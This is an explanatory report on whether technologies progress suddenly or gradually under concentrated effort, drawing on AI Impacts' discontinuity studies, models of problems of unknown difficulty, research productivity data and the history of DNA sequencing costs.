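# Sudden or gradual: how technologies have progressed under concentrated effort

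## What counts as sudden progress and how it is measured

Engineers and historians track a technology with measures such as the cost of reading a genome, the top speed of a car or the length of the longest bridge. Most of these measures improve a little at a time, but a few have jumped, and others have shifted to a much faster pace and kept it up. When governments or firms put a great deal of money and many people onto one technical problem of unknown difficulty, it is hard to predict which of these patterns will follow. The difference matters to anyone who has to plan for the result, because a gradual advance gives some years of warning and a sudden one may give none.

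AI Impacts, a project that Berkeley researchers founded to study the future of artificial intelligence, turned to the history of technology because people in the field disagreed about whether AI would approach human-level ability in a leap. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) proposes starting from a base rate, meaning how often an outcome occurred in comparable past cases, and then adjusting it for whatever is special about AI. According to AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, some of the futures people plan for arguably require a large leap, such as one in which a single party gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* reported that the project offered bounties of $50 to $500 for a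 strong historical example of such a leap.

### The terms

A *metric* is a quantity used to track progress. In an invented example, the metric is how high the world's best pump can lift water, which was 100 metres in 1900, 120 in 1910 and 140 in 1920. The trend is 2 metres a year. The table shows four ways the series could continue.

| Year | Steady trend | Jump | Change of rate | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
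| 1920 | 140 | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| 1930 | 160 | 200 | 160 | 260 |
| 1940 | 180 | 220 | 260 | 360 |
| 1950 | 200 | 240 | 360 | 460 |

A *jump*, which AI Impacts calls a discontinuity, is a single advance that far exceeds the level the earlier trend predicted for that date. The 200-metre pump of 1930 exceeds the prediction by 40 metres. The old trend would have taken another 20 years to cover those 40 metres, so the size of the jump is 20 years. After the jump, progress continues at the old pace.

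A *change of rate* is a lasting shift in the speed of progress, with or without a jump in level. Here the pumps reach 160 metres on schedule and then gain 10 metres a year instead of 2. No single year's record is very remarkable, since the 1931 pump, at 170 metres, is only four years ahead of the old trend.

A *threshold* is a level that one property must reach before a technology counts on the metric. Suppose that a pump counts only if it can run for an hour. A new type lifts 60 metres in 1910 and gains 10 metres every year, but it seizes up within minutes. By 1920 it lifts higher than the official record. In 1930 it first runs for an hour and enters the series at 260 metres, fifty years ahead of the trend, although its lift has grown steadily since 1910.

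Grace (2020) suggests in *Discontinuous progress in history*, her account of AI Impacts' findings, that the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic brought a sudden jump in crossing speed because aircraft had become much faster before they had the range to cross. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liners in 1909. With enough range, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships. But no aircraft could fly the necessary 1,600 miles or so until after the First World War. Alcock and Brown crossed in 1919 at about four times the liners' record speed, and AI Impacts puts the jump in the speed of carrying a military payload across the ocean at 351 years. Someone tracking range and speed separately could perhaps have predicted the jump. Grace makes that point about the intercontinental missile, which had to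 be extremely fast to cross at all.

### From records to years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the procedure as of December 2019. The researchers gathered around ninety suggestions of abrupt change from a Facebook question, a Quora question, the bounties and image searches for steep-looking graphs. For each suggestion they pursued, they looked for a metric of natural interest with usable records. For the cotton gin, a machine that removes seeds from cotton, the metric might be cotton ginned per worker per day, cost, or the number of injured workers. They excluded metrics that someone could construct to contain a jump, such as the weekly delivery of seltzer to one particular street.

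At each new record they then asked what the earlier trend would have led one to expect. They drew that trend as a straight line or as an exponential, which grows by a constant percentage a year, and leaned towards the exponential when in doubt. A researcher chose by eye which stretch of the past to use. The rate is simply the average progress between the first and last points of that stretch, and the size of the jump follows from it:

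size in years = (new record − last record) ÷ earlier progress per year − years since the last record

In AI Impacts' example, a metric has been rising by 2 units a year and stands at 600. Five years later it reaches 800. That 200-unit increase would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate, but it took five, so the jump is 95 years. For an exponential trend, the calculation is the same but uses the logarithms of the values.

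The formula gives zero if nothing happens for a century and the missing progress then arrives all at once. The researchers keep the old rate after one surprisingly fast advance and start a new, faster trend only after two in a row. They skip any point with fewer than two earlier points, since there is no trend to compare it with. They also exclude the first step from nothing to something, because the formula would count the first scooter of a given brand as infinitely many years of progress in scooters of that brand.

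AI Impacts measures jumps in years of progress at the earlier pace, reporting those of at least 10 years and calling those of at least 100 years large. These cut-offs reflect how surprising an advance was given that pace, not how big it was. An advance must be about a thousand times better than expected to count as a 10-year jump if the metric had been doubling every year, but only 65 percent better to count as a 100-year jump if it had been growing by half a percent a year.

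In the last step, a researcher judges whether each jump clearly departs from any plausible reading of the earlier trend. If it does, it is called a *robust jump*. The judgement is needed because, if the earlier records scatter widely, any line through them predicts poorly, and a new point far from the line should not be very surprising. Only 20 of the 88 jumps of ten years or more passed this test. It is also the step that another team would find hardest to repeat. Grace, who made the judgements, expected that more work might change her list of ten large robust events by one or two, and said she would be surprised if it gained or lost more than three.

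### The *Great Eastern*

The SS *Great Eastern*, an iron steamship designed by the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel and launched in 1858, shows most clearly how much the shape of the trend matters. Its tonnage, an old measure of cargo capacity calculated from a ship's length and width, was 22,990. No long data series exists for the largest ships of all kinds, so *Historic trends in ship size* (AI Impacts, 2019) compared it with the largest battleships of the Royal Navy. These seem a fair stand-in, because the largest ship in the world in 1855, the liner *Persia*, was only a few percent bigger than the biggest of them. The trend for all ships therefore cannot have been much steeper.

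The navy's largest ship had grown from 1,522 tons in 1637 to 3,853 tons in 1855, or about 0.43 percent a year. The *Great Eastern* was six times as large as the latter. At 0.43 percent a year a sixfold increase takes about 419 years, and three had passed, which leaves a jump of 416 years. By displacement, the weight of water that a ship pushes aside, AI Impacts gets 407 years. (A straight line through the same two tonnages would have given almost 1,800, so the exponential is the more forgiving of the two standard shapes.)

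The trouble is that the warships had not grown by a constant percentage. Their growth had been speeding up. AI Impacts found that one divided by the cube of the tonnage falls in a nearly straight line over the whole period, so that

tonnage = (1 ÷ (c × year + d))^(1/3)

for some constants c and d. This is a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever faster and reaches infinity at a definite date, in this case about 1869. Measured along it, the *Great Eastern* is 11 years early by tonnage and 13 by displacement. The same curve also removes every jump of ten years or more from the navy's own series, which on the usual fits has eleven of them in tonnage alone.

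The hyperbola is weak evidence against the *Great Eastern* being a large jump, because it leaves no room for one. It predicts ships of unlimited size by 1869, so no ship of 1858, however large, could be more than about 11 years early. The trend was also wrong within a few years, since by many measures nobody built a larger ship for some four decades. Its better fit to the past does show that 400 years is far too exact a figure and that big increases were already becoming common, but it doesn't make the *Great Eastern* an ordinary next step.

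Nuño Sempere, in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, measures the jump by length and puts it at 41 years. He notes that the ship was 211 metres long, not quite twice the length of its predecessors, and that no ship exceeded that length until 1899. His figure is lower than 416 partly because a ship scaled up 1.8 times in every direction holds nearly six times as much, and partly because he counted the years until the record fell, while AI Impacts extended the trend from before the ship.

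### Metric, time resolution and missing data

The first transatlantic telegraph cable, also from 1858, worked for about a month. It took 16 hours to carry a 98-word message, while the fastest ships took more than a week. AI Impacts calculates a jump of 2,085 years for a 140-character message. Grace points out that a ship would have been quicker for a message of more than about 1,400 words, so the cable was no progress on that metric. The scale used for a single metric can also change the size of the jump. Sempere calculates that when travellers could first go round the world by liner and train, around 1870, the jump was 740 years measured in days saved and 1,986 years measured in halvings of the travel time.

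How often a series has data points, its time resolution, affects whether a change of rate looks like a jump. In the pump table, the change-of-rate series reads 160 in 1930 and 260 in 1940. Someone with only those two readings would calculate a jump of 40 years, while yearly readings would have shown a run of modest gains. Land speed records are a real example of a series with frequent data points. Around the arrival of jet-propelled cars, the pace went from 1.8 to 164 miles an hour per year, but records were set so often that AI Impacts found no jump of ten years against a single straight line. It found four when it treated the series as several separate lines. Book production has the opposite problem, with a data point only every fifty or hundred years. AI Impacts measured large jumps after the printing press, but Grace gives them little weight, because such a coarse and noisy series will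 sometimes be a century off by accident. She finds the faster growth after the press more convincing, with the doubling time falling from 104 years to 43.

Gaps in the record can distort these measurements even more. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 counts as a jump of 10 to 25 years, and two obscure gins of 1747 and 1788 as jumps of more than a thousand years each. AI Impacts suspects that the two larger figures may reflect only its ignorance of the machines in between. If the obscure gins had been missing from the record too, Whitney's would have looked far more sudden. This bias is probably common. In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, Korzekwa (2022) recalls often being surprised to find lesser-known progress just before a famous advance, enough to shrink the apparent jump drastically or remove it. Careful bookkeeping can have the opposite effect. When AI Impacts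 knows only that an advance came between 2010 and 2015, it enters 2015, and when a value is uncertain, it enters the lowest plausible one. Both choices shrink that jump and may enlarge the next.

Some readers have concluded that trying to classify progress as sudden or gradual is hopeless. A commenter on *a prior for technological discontinuities*, a survey of fifty technologies, complained that with enough hindsight and enough variables anything can be made to look continuous, and asked whether progress in large ships was continuous from the standpoint of Tokugawa Japan. The first objection is a good reason to choose a metric before looking at the results, and to choose one that people cared about at the time. The second objection is valid. A technology can improve smoothly on a metric and still overwhelm everyone who was not following it, so a finding of "no jump" does not mean that there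 was time to prepare.

### The choice of cases

The following sections cover DNA sequencing, energy harvesting (solar cells and thermoelectric generators), the fission bomb, controlled fusion, superconductors and protein structure prediction. This report includes these fields because the efforts behind them were large and their outcomes differed widely. A *concentrated effort* here means that the money and people devoted to one goal grew much faster over a few years than the field had grown before.

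Cases chosen for their contrasting outcomes can illustrate mechanisms, such as how a threshold held results back until they arrived together, or how competing laboratories kept each step small. They can't be used to estimate how often a large effort ends in a jump, because the selection fixes the proportions in advance. Famous fields are also better documented than obscure projects that failed. How much the effort itself contributed remains open to argument, because no field can be compared with the same field without the money. AI Impacts' larger collection is also affected by selection. Its researchers looked for jumps, so AI Impacts treats the share of trends that had one as a loose upper bound for similar technologies.

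That collection also left open how effort affects the likelihood of jumps. Several of its most striking jumps came in metrics that hardly anyone was trying to raise. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds. The Paris Gun, which the German army used to shell Paris in the First World War, sent shells about 25 miles up, when the previous record known to AI Impacts was around one mile, but it was meant to frighten Parisians rather than to reach great heights. However, a participant in the discussion of *a prior for technological discontinuities* recalled that several of AI Impacts' jumps had followed sudden jumps in spending, and another replied that jumps in spending should be kept separate from jumps in the technology itself. In 2020, Grace listed first among her questions for future work whether trends are less likely to jump when more effort goes more directly into maximising them.

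## What concentrated effort should do when difficulty is unknown

Whether a jump in spending produces a jump in the technology depends on how hard the problem is, and for many research goals nobody knows. Planners can estimate fairly well what it would cost to give every child a laptop, but no one can estimate, even to within a factor of ten, the cost of developing an economical fusion reactor or proving the Goldbach conjecture (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes). In the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Owen Cotton-Barratt describes a way to quantify such problems.

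His model gives each problem a fixed difficulty, D. *Cumulative effort* is all the work that people have spent on the problem up to a given date. Below D that work produces nothing, and at D the whole solution arrives. Looking back, one would see a single sharp step. Looking ahead, nobody knows where the step is, so the chance of success rises gradually with effort. If a problem has resisted an effort of x, the chance that it yields by the time the total reaches y is

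chance of success = 1 − (x/y)^α

where α (alpha) is a positive number that sets how fast the chance grows.

### Where the formula comes from

The formula follows from assuming a scale-free prior. A prior is the set of probabilities someone holds before seeing the evidence, and it is scale-free if it favours no particular size of answer. Suppose one field has failed for 100 units of effort and another for a million. If we know nothing about the scale of either problem, the first should have the same chance of success before 200 units as the second has before two million, because the chance depends only on the ratio of later effort to earlier effort. Two doublings make a quadrupling, so the chance of still having failed after a quadrupling must be the square of the chance of having failed after one doubling. The only continuous rule that works this way for every ratio is a power of x/y.

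This is a Pareto distribution. Fallenstein and Mennen (2013) had already proposed it in *Predicting AGI* for the difficulty of building a general-purpose AI. The scale-free prior isn't a proper probability distribution, because it puts infinite weight near zero. The failures so far fix this by ruling out every difficulty below x.

A small α means a thick tail, with a lot of probability on enormous difficulties. If x units of effort have not yet succeeded, the next unit has about an α/x chance of success, and the chance of having succeeded reaches 50% when total effort reaches 2^(1/α) times x. The table applies three values of α to a field that has already put in 100 units.

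| α | Chance of success per doubling of total effort | Chance by 125 units | Chance by 1,000 units | Total effort for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7% | 2% | 21% | about 100,000 |
| 0.3 | 19% | 6.5% | 50% | about 1,000 |
| 1 | 50% | 20% | 90% | 200 |

When α is 1 or less, the average difficulty is infinite, so it is safer to talk about the effort needed for an even chance of success than about the expected effort.

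### Steady, growing and sudden effort

Suppose that α is 0.3 and that the field took 20 years to spend its 100 units, at 5 a year. Five more years at that pace bring the total to 125 and give about a 6.5 percent chance of success. A five-year programme that brings the total to 1,000 gives about a 50 percent chance, but it adds 900 units, which would take 180 years at the old pace.

Effort could continue in three ways. Constant effort stays at 5 units a year. Growing effort starts at 10 units a year and rises by 10 percent annually. Sudden effort runs at 180 units a year for five years, then drops back to 5.

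| Chance of success within | Constant effort | Growing effort | Sudden effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 6.5% | 13% | 50% |
| 10 years | 11% | 25% | 50% |
| 20 years | 19% | 44% | 51% |

Under constant effort, the yearly chance of success falls from about 1.5 percent to 0.75 percent after twenty years, because each year's 5 units are a shrinking share of the total effort so far. Growing effort keeps the yearly chance at 2.8 percent, because the total grows by 10 percent every year. With sudden effort, the chance is 27 percent in the programme's first year but only about 6 percent in the fifth, if it hasn't succeeded in the first four years.

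If the programme fails, five more years at the old pace would have less than a 1 percent chance of success, down from 6.5 percent before. The failure also rules out a large range of difficulty levels that had seemed quite likely.

If the programme succeeds at the end of its third year, cumulative effort will have reached 640 units. Reaching that total at the old pace would have taken 108 years, so the breakthrough comes 105 years early by the calendar, though it takes the same cumulative effort. A sudden increase in spending can therefore account for much of what looks like a sudden advance, and anyone who could see the budget would have had some warning.

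### Choosing α

Ignorance of a problem's difficulty is enough to derive a power law, but not its exponent, α. Cotton-Barratt suggests estimating α from a very broad class of problems that people have solved. That sample would make problems look too easy unless it also included problems people tried and never solved. Ideally, one would take many problems that were still open after a known amount of work and count how many were solved before that amount doubled. If 19 in 100 were, α would be about 0.3.

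Dates are easier to find than amounts of work. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a forecasting report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson lists eleven ambitious research goals that were achieved. They took a median of 75 years, though he notes the selection bias in a list of successes. For notable mathematical conjectures, he cites a chance of resolution of about 1 in 170 per year of research. For AGI, he favours a chance of success in the first year between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. He takes 4.3 percent a year, the average growth of American research effort since 1930, as the normal growth of a field. At that rate, his range for AGI corresponds to an α between roughly 0.02 and 0.23.

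These are one person's judgements about one goal, and Davidson calls the arguments behind them fairly weak, but they suggest that 0.3 is on the high side. The value α = 1 looks far too high for this kind of goal. It is close to Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of success after n straight failures at 1 in n + 2. Davidson rejects that rule for AGI because it starts from a 50 percent chance on the first try.

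Cotton-Barratt finds it easier to ask for a ceiling, the largest amount of work the problem could plausibly need. He spreads the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale between the work already done and the ceiling, so that each doubling gets the same share. For the next unit of effort, a ceiling of 28 times the work already done is equivalent to an α of 0.3, a ceiling of 1,000 times to 0.14, and a ceiling of a million times to 0.07. Most people who say they have no idea how hard a problem is should probably accept one of the lower values.

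Davidson's model treats α as uncertain and lowers its estimate after each failure. It assumes that each 1 percent rise in cumulative researcher-years has the same unknown chance of success. An initial estimate of 1 in 300 is equivalent to an α of about 0.33. If cumulative researcher-years then grow tenfold without success, about 231 tries have failed, and the estimate falls to about 1 in 530, or an α of 0.19. A failed crash programme would leave the field with even worse prospects than the simple formula gives.

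The goal may also be impossible, however much work is done. Someone who is 80 percent sure that it is possible should lower the programme's estimated chance of success from 50 percent to 40 percent, and if the programme fails, should then be only about 67 percent sure that the goal is possible.

The model also goes wrong in other ways when people know more than it assumes. In the Global Priorities Project article's example, an unknown task is combined with a predictable one that takes 1,000 units, so success is impossible below 1,000 and may be quite likely just above it. If a slow but certain method would require 100,000 units, much of the probability is at that figure. A Pareto distribution also implies that success could come at any minute, but another $100 clearly will not finish fusion today. Fallenstein and Mennen's version avoids this last problem because, as MIRI's *New Paper* explains,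 they were predicting when researchers would have a clear idea of how much work remained, which comes before reaching the goal.

### When extra effort makes the difference

*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (Fin Moorhouse, writing as finm, 2024) uses the evenly spread version to argue that the wider the uncertainty, the less likely any given extra effort is to decide the outcome. Suppose the rest of the world will have spent 1,000 units of effort by some deadline and a new group can add 100. Someone who puts the difficulty at exactly 1,050 will think success depends on the group. If the difficulty could lie anywhere from 500 to 2,000, the group raises the chance of success by only 7 percentage points. For a range of 100 to 10,000 it adds 2 points, and for 10 to 100,000 it adds 1.

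A programme that multiplies the total by ten is less affected by this, because it covers a good part of even a wide range. In the example field, which has already used 100 units, such a programme has a 50 percent chance of success if the ceiling is 10,000 units, and still has a 17 percent chance if the ceiling is 100 million.

Cotton-Barratt replied that a single best guess can also make extra effort look worse than it is. If the guess is that a problem needs 5,000 units of effort and the group can only bring the total to 1,100, the work seems pointless, although the problem might be much easier than that. He added that extra effort often brings forward a solution that would have come anyway. finm agreed with both points and explained that the model assumes a deadline. The second point is more useful for the history of technology, because the size of a jump measures how early an advance arrived.

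### Goals with many parts

Few metrics depend on one breakthrough. The speed of a car or the cost of a solar panel reflects hundreds of separate improvements. According to a standard argument, this should keep progress smooth when many people work on a problem, because they divide it into smaller ones, and a sudden advance on one of these rarely causes a sudden advance overall.

For *substitutable* parts, where each gain adds to the total whatever happens to the others, the reason is averaging. If 100 independent projects each have an even chance of adding one point, the total will nearly always land between 40 and 60. A single project with an even chance of adding 100 points has the same average, but it will add either 100 points or none. Researchers also tend to go for the easiest large gains first, so later ones are harder to find. Averaging works less well if one project is worth more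 than all the others combined, or if they all depend on the same discovery.

When parts are *complementary*, each limits how much the others can contribute. If a computer spends half its time calculating and half waiting for memory, a processor ten times faster makes the whole machine only 1.8 times faster. Memory is now the bottleneck, so the next improvement has to come from memory.

This part of the argument applies only to a machine that already works. If the goal is all-or-nothing, complementary parts have the opposite effect. The result stays at zero until the last part works, and then all the earlier progress counts at once. The wartime bomb programme had such a goal, and lack of range held back the Atlantic speed record in a similar way.

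With such goals, the chance of success also rises more steeply with the size of the programme. Suppose that success needs three independent parts and that 100 units of effort have already failed on each. At α = 0.3, raising the effort on each part to 125 units gives about 3 chances in 10,000 that all three will work. Raising it to 1,000 on each gives about 12 percent. The larger programme is nearly eight times as likely to succeed on any one part, but more than 400 times as likely to succeed on all three. Davidson found a related effect when he modelled AGI as a set of separate goals, all of them necessary, which lowered the chance of success in the first decades of research.

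If the only metric is the final result, a field in which no parts work looks the same as one in which all but one do. Tracking the parts separately helps, though perhaps less than one would hope. Cotton-Barratt warns that a single sub-question may account for nearly all of the difficulty, in which case finishing two parts out of three is only a very small step.

### What steady improvement has cost

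The smooth curves of successful technologies can give the impression that the effort behind them was steady too. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, checked this by splitting growth into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

The main case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years, or 35 percent growth a year. The paper estimates the number of researchers by dividing the research spending of 30 chip firms and 11 equipment makers by the wage of highly skilled workers. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. If researchers had stayed as productive, the growth rate would also have risen 18-fold, but it stayed about the same. The paper finds the same pattern in nearly every other case it examines.

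| Field | Period | Rise in research effort | Productivity per year | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | −6.8% | 10 years |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | −9.9% | 7 years |
| Wheat yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | −6.1% | 11 years |
| Cotton yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | +1.3% | (rising) |
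| Whole US economy | since the 1930s | 23-fold | about −5% | 13 years |

The size of the decline for chips depends on whose research is counted. Across the industry it ranges from 8-fold to 26-fold, while for Intel alone it is 347-fold. The blog Nintil raises the possibility that Intel is behind the result, which would mean that some companies got worse at research rather than that ideas got harder to find. That seems unlikely to explain most of the decline. Intel accounted for only 0.4 percent of the industry's estimated research spending in 1971, so its own figure mostly reflects its growth from a start-up into a giant, and the 18-fold figure also covers other firms.

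Whether research seems to be getting harder depends on the units. In "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", Bloom and colleagues count ideas as percentage improvements, and they concede that a more accurate title might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. The number of transistors added per researcher, by contrast, has risen sharply. Research also doesn't always get harder from the start. By some of their measures, cancer research became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then less productive.

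Bloom and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which research productivity falls as the technology improves. Their estimates imply that research productivity halves when chips become about 32 times denser, while for the US economy as a whole it halves after an improvement of about 23 percent. Chip research gets harder quickly mainly because chips have improved so quickly.

If the number of chip researchers had suddenly risen tenfold and stayed there, progress in this model would at first have been ten times as fast. A 32-fold improvement would have taken about a year and a half instead of ten years. By then the growth rate would have fallen by half, and it would have kept falling. A one-off increase in effort therefore speeds up progress only temporarily, and a lasting change in the rate requires effort that keeps growing.

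Davidson connects this kind of model to the power law for single breakthroughs. In the model, each 1 percent rise in cumulative research improves the technology by a fixed percentage. If each such improvement is equally likely to reach the level a breakthrough needs, then so is each 1 percent rise in cumulative research, which is the assumption behind the formula with α. Exponentially growing effort then gives both a steady rate of improvement and a steady yearly chance of a breakthrough. The assumption that each improvement is equally likely to succeed is the weaker one, because the required level may not be equally likely to lie anywhere on a logarithmic scale.

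Both models probably overstate how well sudden programmes do. Bloom and colleagues point out that doubling research within a year could lead to duplicated work and less talented recruits, problems that a gradual increase might mostly avoid. To check their results, they tried a version in which useful work grows only as the ¾ power of research effort. In the example field, going from 5 to 180 units a year would then yield about 15 times as much useful work instead of 36 times, and the programme's chance of success would drop from 50 percent to about 37 percent.

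## DNA sequencing

The US government raised its spending on DNA sequencing several-fold during the 1990s, and from 2001 it kept unusually detailed records of the cost. Sequencing means reading the order of the four chemical units, or bases (A, C, G and T), that make up a DNA molecule. One copy of the human genome has about three billion bases. Machines of that period could read at most about a thousand in a row, so laboratories broke the DNA into fragments, read each fragment and had a computer join these *reads* where they overlapped. They also read every base several times to catch errors and close gaps. The average number of readings per base is the *coverage*.

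### Sanger's method

In 1973, Walter Gilbert and Allan Maxam reported a sequence of 24 bases that had taken them two years, or one base a month (Shendure, Balasubramanian and colleagues, *DNA sequencing at 40*, 2017). Around 1976, two new methods could read hundreds of bases in an afternoon. One came from Maxam and Gilbert, the other from Frederick Sanger and Alan Coulson, and Sanger's became the standard.

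Sanger's method reads DNA by copying it. A polymerase, an enzyme that copies DNA, extends a short starter strand along the fragment, adding one base at a time. The chemist runs this reaction in four tubes, each containing a little of a defective version of a different base, which ends the copy wherever it is added. In the A tube, some copies stop at the first A, some at the second, and so on. An electric field then pulls the copies through a gel. Short strands travel faster than long ones, so their positions show their lengths. If the G tube yields copies 1 base longer than the starter, the A tube copies 2 and 5 bases longer, and the T tube copies 3 and 4 bases longer, the new strand begins GATTA.

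Sequencing went from one base a month to hundreds in an afternoon, a gain of several thousand times and probably the largest single step in its history. Small research groups made this step without a national programme. The earlier record consists of a couple of very short sequences, too little to sensibly estimate how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress.

By 1987, automated machines using Sanger's method could read about 1,000 bases a day. At that speed, one machine would have needed about 8,000 years to read the human genome once.

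### The Human Genome Project

The first estimate of the cost of sequencing the human genome, about $100 million, came from a University of California proposal and a workshop in 1985. Three years later, before the work had properly begun, a National Academy of Sciences report proposed $200 million a year for fifteen years, or $3 billion, thirty times the first estimate. The proposed spending was more than double what the federal government had been spending on the genetics of all species, according to *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* (Wetterstrand and LoTempio, 2026), a history by staff of the US genome institute.

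*Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990), the official plan from the NIH and the U.S. Department of Energy, kept the budget of $200 million a year for about fifteen years. Work began in October 1990, so the deadline was 2005. Anderson reported in *Genome Project Planners Vie For Leadership* that the government requested $128 million when it was spending $53 million.

The planners of the Human Genome Project expected to sequence little of the genome at first. In the first five years, they aimed mainly to map landmarks along the chromosomes. They also aimed to sequence 10 million bases of human DNA, a third of one percent of the total, and to develop a way to sequence on a large scale for $0.50 a base. They expected to find 100,000 genes, but the true number is nearer 20,000.

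However, they knew more about this problem than the model of unknown difficulty assumes. Sanger's method already worked, so enough money and time would almost certainly have been sufficient. But they didn't know the price, and sceptics doubted that it could ever become reasonable, because the process had many independent steps and each had to work well.

The laboratories brought the price down by improving the individual steps. They gave each of the four chain-ending bases its own coloured dye, so that one reaction could replace four. They replaced slab gels, which somebody had to pour and load, with machines that drew the DNA through fine capillary tubes. Magnetic beads made it easier to purify the DNA automatically, and new software that scored the reliability of each base replaced a lot of editing by hand. According to Hutchison's *DNA sequencing* (2007), the first "sequencing factory"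 existed by 1992. Shendure and colleagues say that progress on individual steps came in fits and spurts, but the overall cost declined steadily throughout the 1990s and capacity doubled every year, as one would expect when many partial improvements average out. By 2001 a few large centres were reading up to 10 million bases a day.

Spending on sequencing itself rose most steeply late in the project. The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which led the American effort, increased its budget for sequencing centres from $23 million in 1996 to $199 million in 2002.

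In the middle of this expansion, Craig Venter's company Celera, founded in 1998, set out to sequence the genome privately, and faster than the public project. The public project cut the genome into large pieces, worked out where each piece belonged, and only then broke the pieces up for reading. Celera skipped the mapping step. It broke up the whole genome at once and used computers to reassemble it, a strategy it had first tried on the fruit fly. The public project brought its deadline forward to 2003, and the budgets of NHGRI's centres add up to $71 million for 1998 and $130 million for 1999. The race probably explains some of that increase, but the budget had already tripled in the two years before. Celera also used the public project's data in its assembly, so its result doesn't clearly show what a private company could have done alone.

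Both sides published drafts in 2001, and the public project declared its sequence finished in 2003, two years ahead of the original deadline. Total US spending was about $2.7 billion, but NHGRI points out that this also paid for maps, other species' genomes, new technology and ethics research. It estimates that the draft cost about $300 million worldwide and the finishing about $150 million. Together, these come to about 15 cents a base, well below the target of 50 cents. Including the mapping and earlier sequencing, the first human genome cost between $500 million and $1 billion. Repeating it with the methods of 2003 would have cost about $50 million.

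The technical definition of "finished" allowed for gaps, and the version published in 2004 had 341. About 8 percent of the genome, mostly long stretches of repeated DNA, was still missing. A short read from such a stretch fits equally well in many places, so collecting more short reads doesn't help. An international consortium closed the gaps in 2022, using machines that read many thousands of bases at a time. These last stretches required reads above a certain length, so short-read sequencing could not have completed them, however cheap it became.

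### The $1,000 genome and sequencing by synthesis

By 2004, a Sanger read of 600 to 700 bases cost about a dollar, and further improvements were becoming marginal. That year NHGRI started a ten-year programme of grants for new sequencing technology, aiming to cut the cost of a genome a hundredfold in five years, to $100,000, and a hundredfold again in the next five, to $1,000. *Genome Technology Development Grants for the Human Genome Project and Beyond* (Schloss, 2026) reports that NHGRI deliberately spread its risk, funding work that ranged from miniature versions of Sanger's method to entirely new ideas. Between 2004 and 2013 it funded 67 academic and commercial lead investigators. More than half had never had a research grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), NHGRI's parent body.

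The technology that took over is called sequencing by synthesis. Sanger's method lets a copy grow, stops it and measures its length afterwards. In sequencing by synthesis, a camera watches the copies as they grow. The version that the British company Solexa developed works as follows:

1. A technician breaks the DNA into short fragments and attaches a known piece of DNA to both ends of each.
2. The fragments stick to a glass surface, where an enzyme copies each one in place until it forms a tight cluster of identical strands. A cluster gives off enough light for a camera to detect.
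3. The machine washes polymerase and all four bases over the surface. Each base carries a dye in its own colour and a chemical block, so every growing strand takes up exactly one base and stops.
4. The camera photographs the surface. The colour of each cluster shows which base it has just added.
5. The machine removes the dyes and the blocks, and the cycle starts again.

Thirty-five cycles produce a very short read of 35 bases, but a single surface holds millions or even billions of clusters, and one wash of chemicals serves them all. The cost is low mainly because the clusters share each step. A computer then finds where each read belongs by comparing it with the reference sequence from the Human Genome Project.

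454 Life Sciences was the first company on the market, and Pincock describes it celebrating the launch of its machine in the autumn of 2005. The machine supplied the strands with one kind of base at a time. When a strand took up a base, it released a by-product that powered a flash from the enzyme fireflies use to glow. Roche bought 454, and Illumina bought Solexa. Applied Biosystems, which had held a monopoly during the Human Genome Project, bought Agencourt, whose method became the basis of the SOLiD machine. Helicos, Complete Genomics and Ion Torrent also competed. By 2017, according to Shendure and colleagues, the 454, SOLiD and Helicos machines were no longer in development and Illumina dominated.

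### The break of 2008

NHGRI's series gives the cost of sequencing a genome at the centres NHGRI funded, from September 2001 to May 2022. The table takes the cost per genome from Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand's *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions* (2026) and the cost per megabase (a million bases) from Wetterstrand and LoTempio.

| Period | Cost per genome | Yearly fall, per genome | Yearly fall, per megabase |
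|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95.3 million to $7.1 million | 1.5-fold | 1.5-fold |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million to $7,743 | 5.5-fold | 8.2-fold |
| October 2011 to May 2022 | $7,743 to $525 | 1.3-fold | 1.3-fold |

A cost that halves every two years, as in Moore's law, falls 1.4-fold a year. Sequencing costs fell slightly faster than that before the break and slightly more slowly after 2011.

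Sequencing cost fell by a factor of 2.3 in the three months to January 2008, which put it 1.7 years ahead of the 2001 to 2007 trend. By the April report it had gained another 1.7 years. AI Impacts starts a new trend after two surprises in a row, and no later report came close to the ten years ahead of trend that it counts as a jump. On these figures, the rate of progress changed in 2008, but there was no jump.

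By October 2008 the cost was 6 years ahead of the old trend, and by October 2011 it was 12 years ahead. With only the readings for October 2007 and October 2011, these accumulated gains would have looked like a single 12-year jump. If the old trend is measured from April 2004 instead of 2001, it is slower and the lead in 2011 grows to about 19 years, but the first step is still only 2.6 years.

The faster pace lasted only about four years. The cost then fell more slowly than it had under Sanger's method, so by May 2022, when a genome cost $525, the lead over the old trend had shrunk to about 8 years. On the old trend, a genome would have cost about $14,000 in May 2022 and $525 in early 2030.

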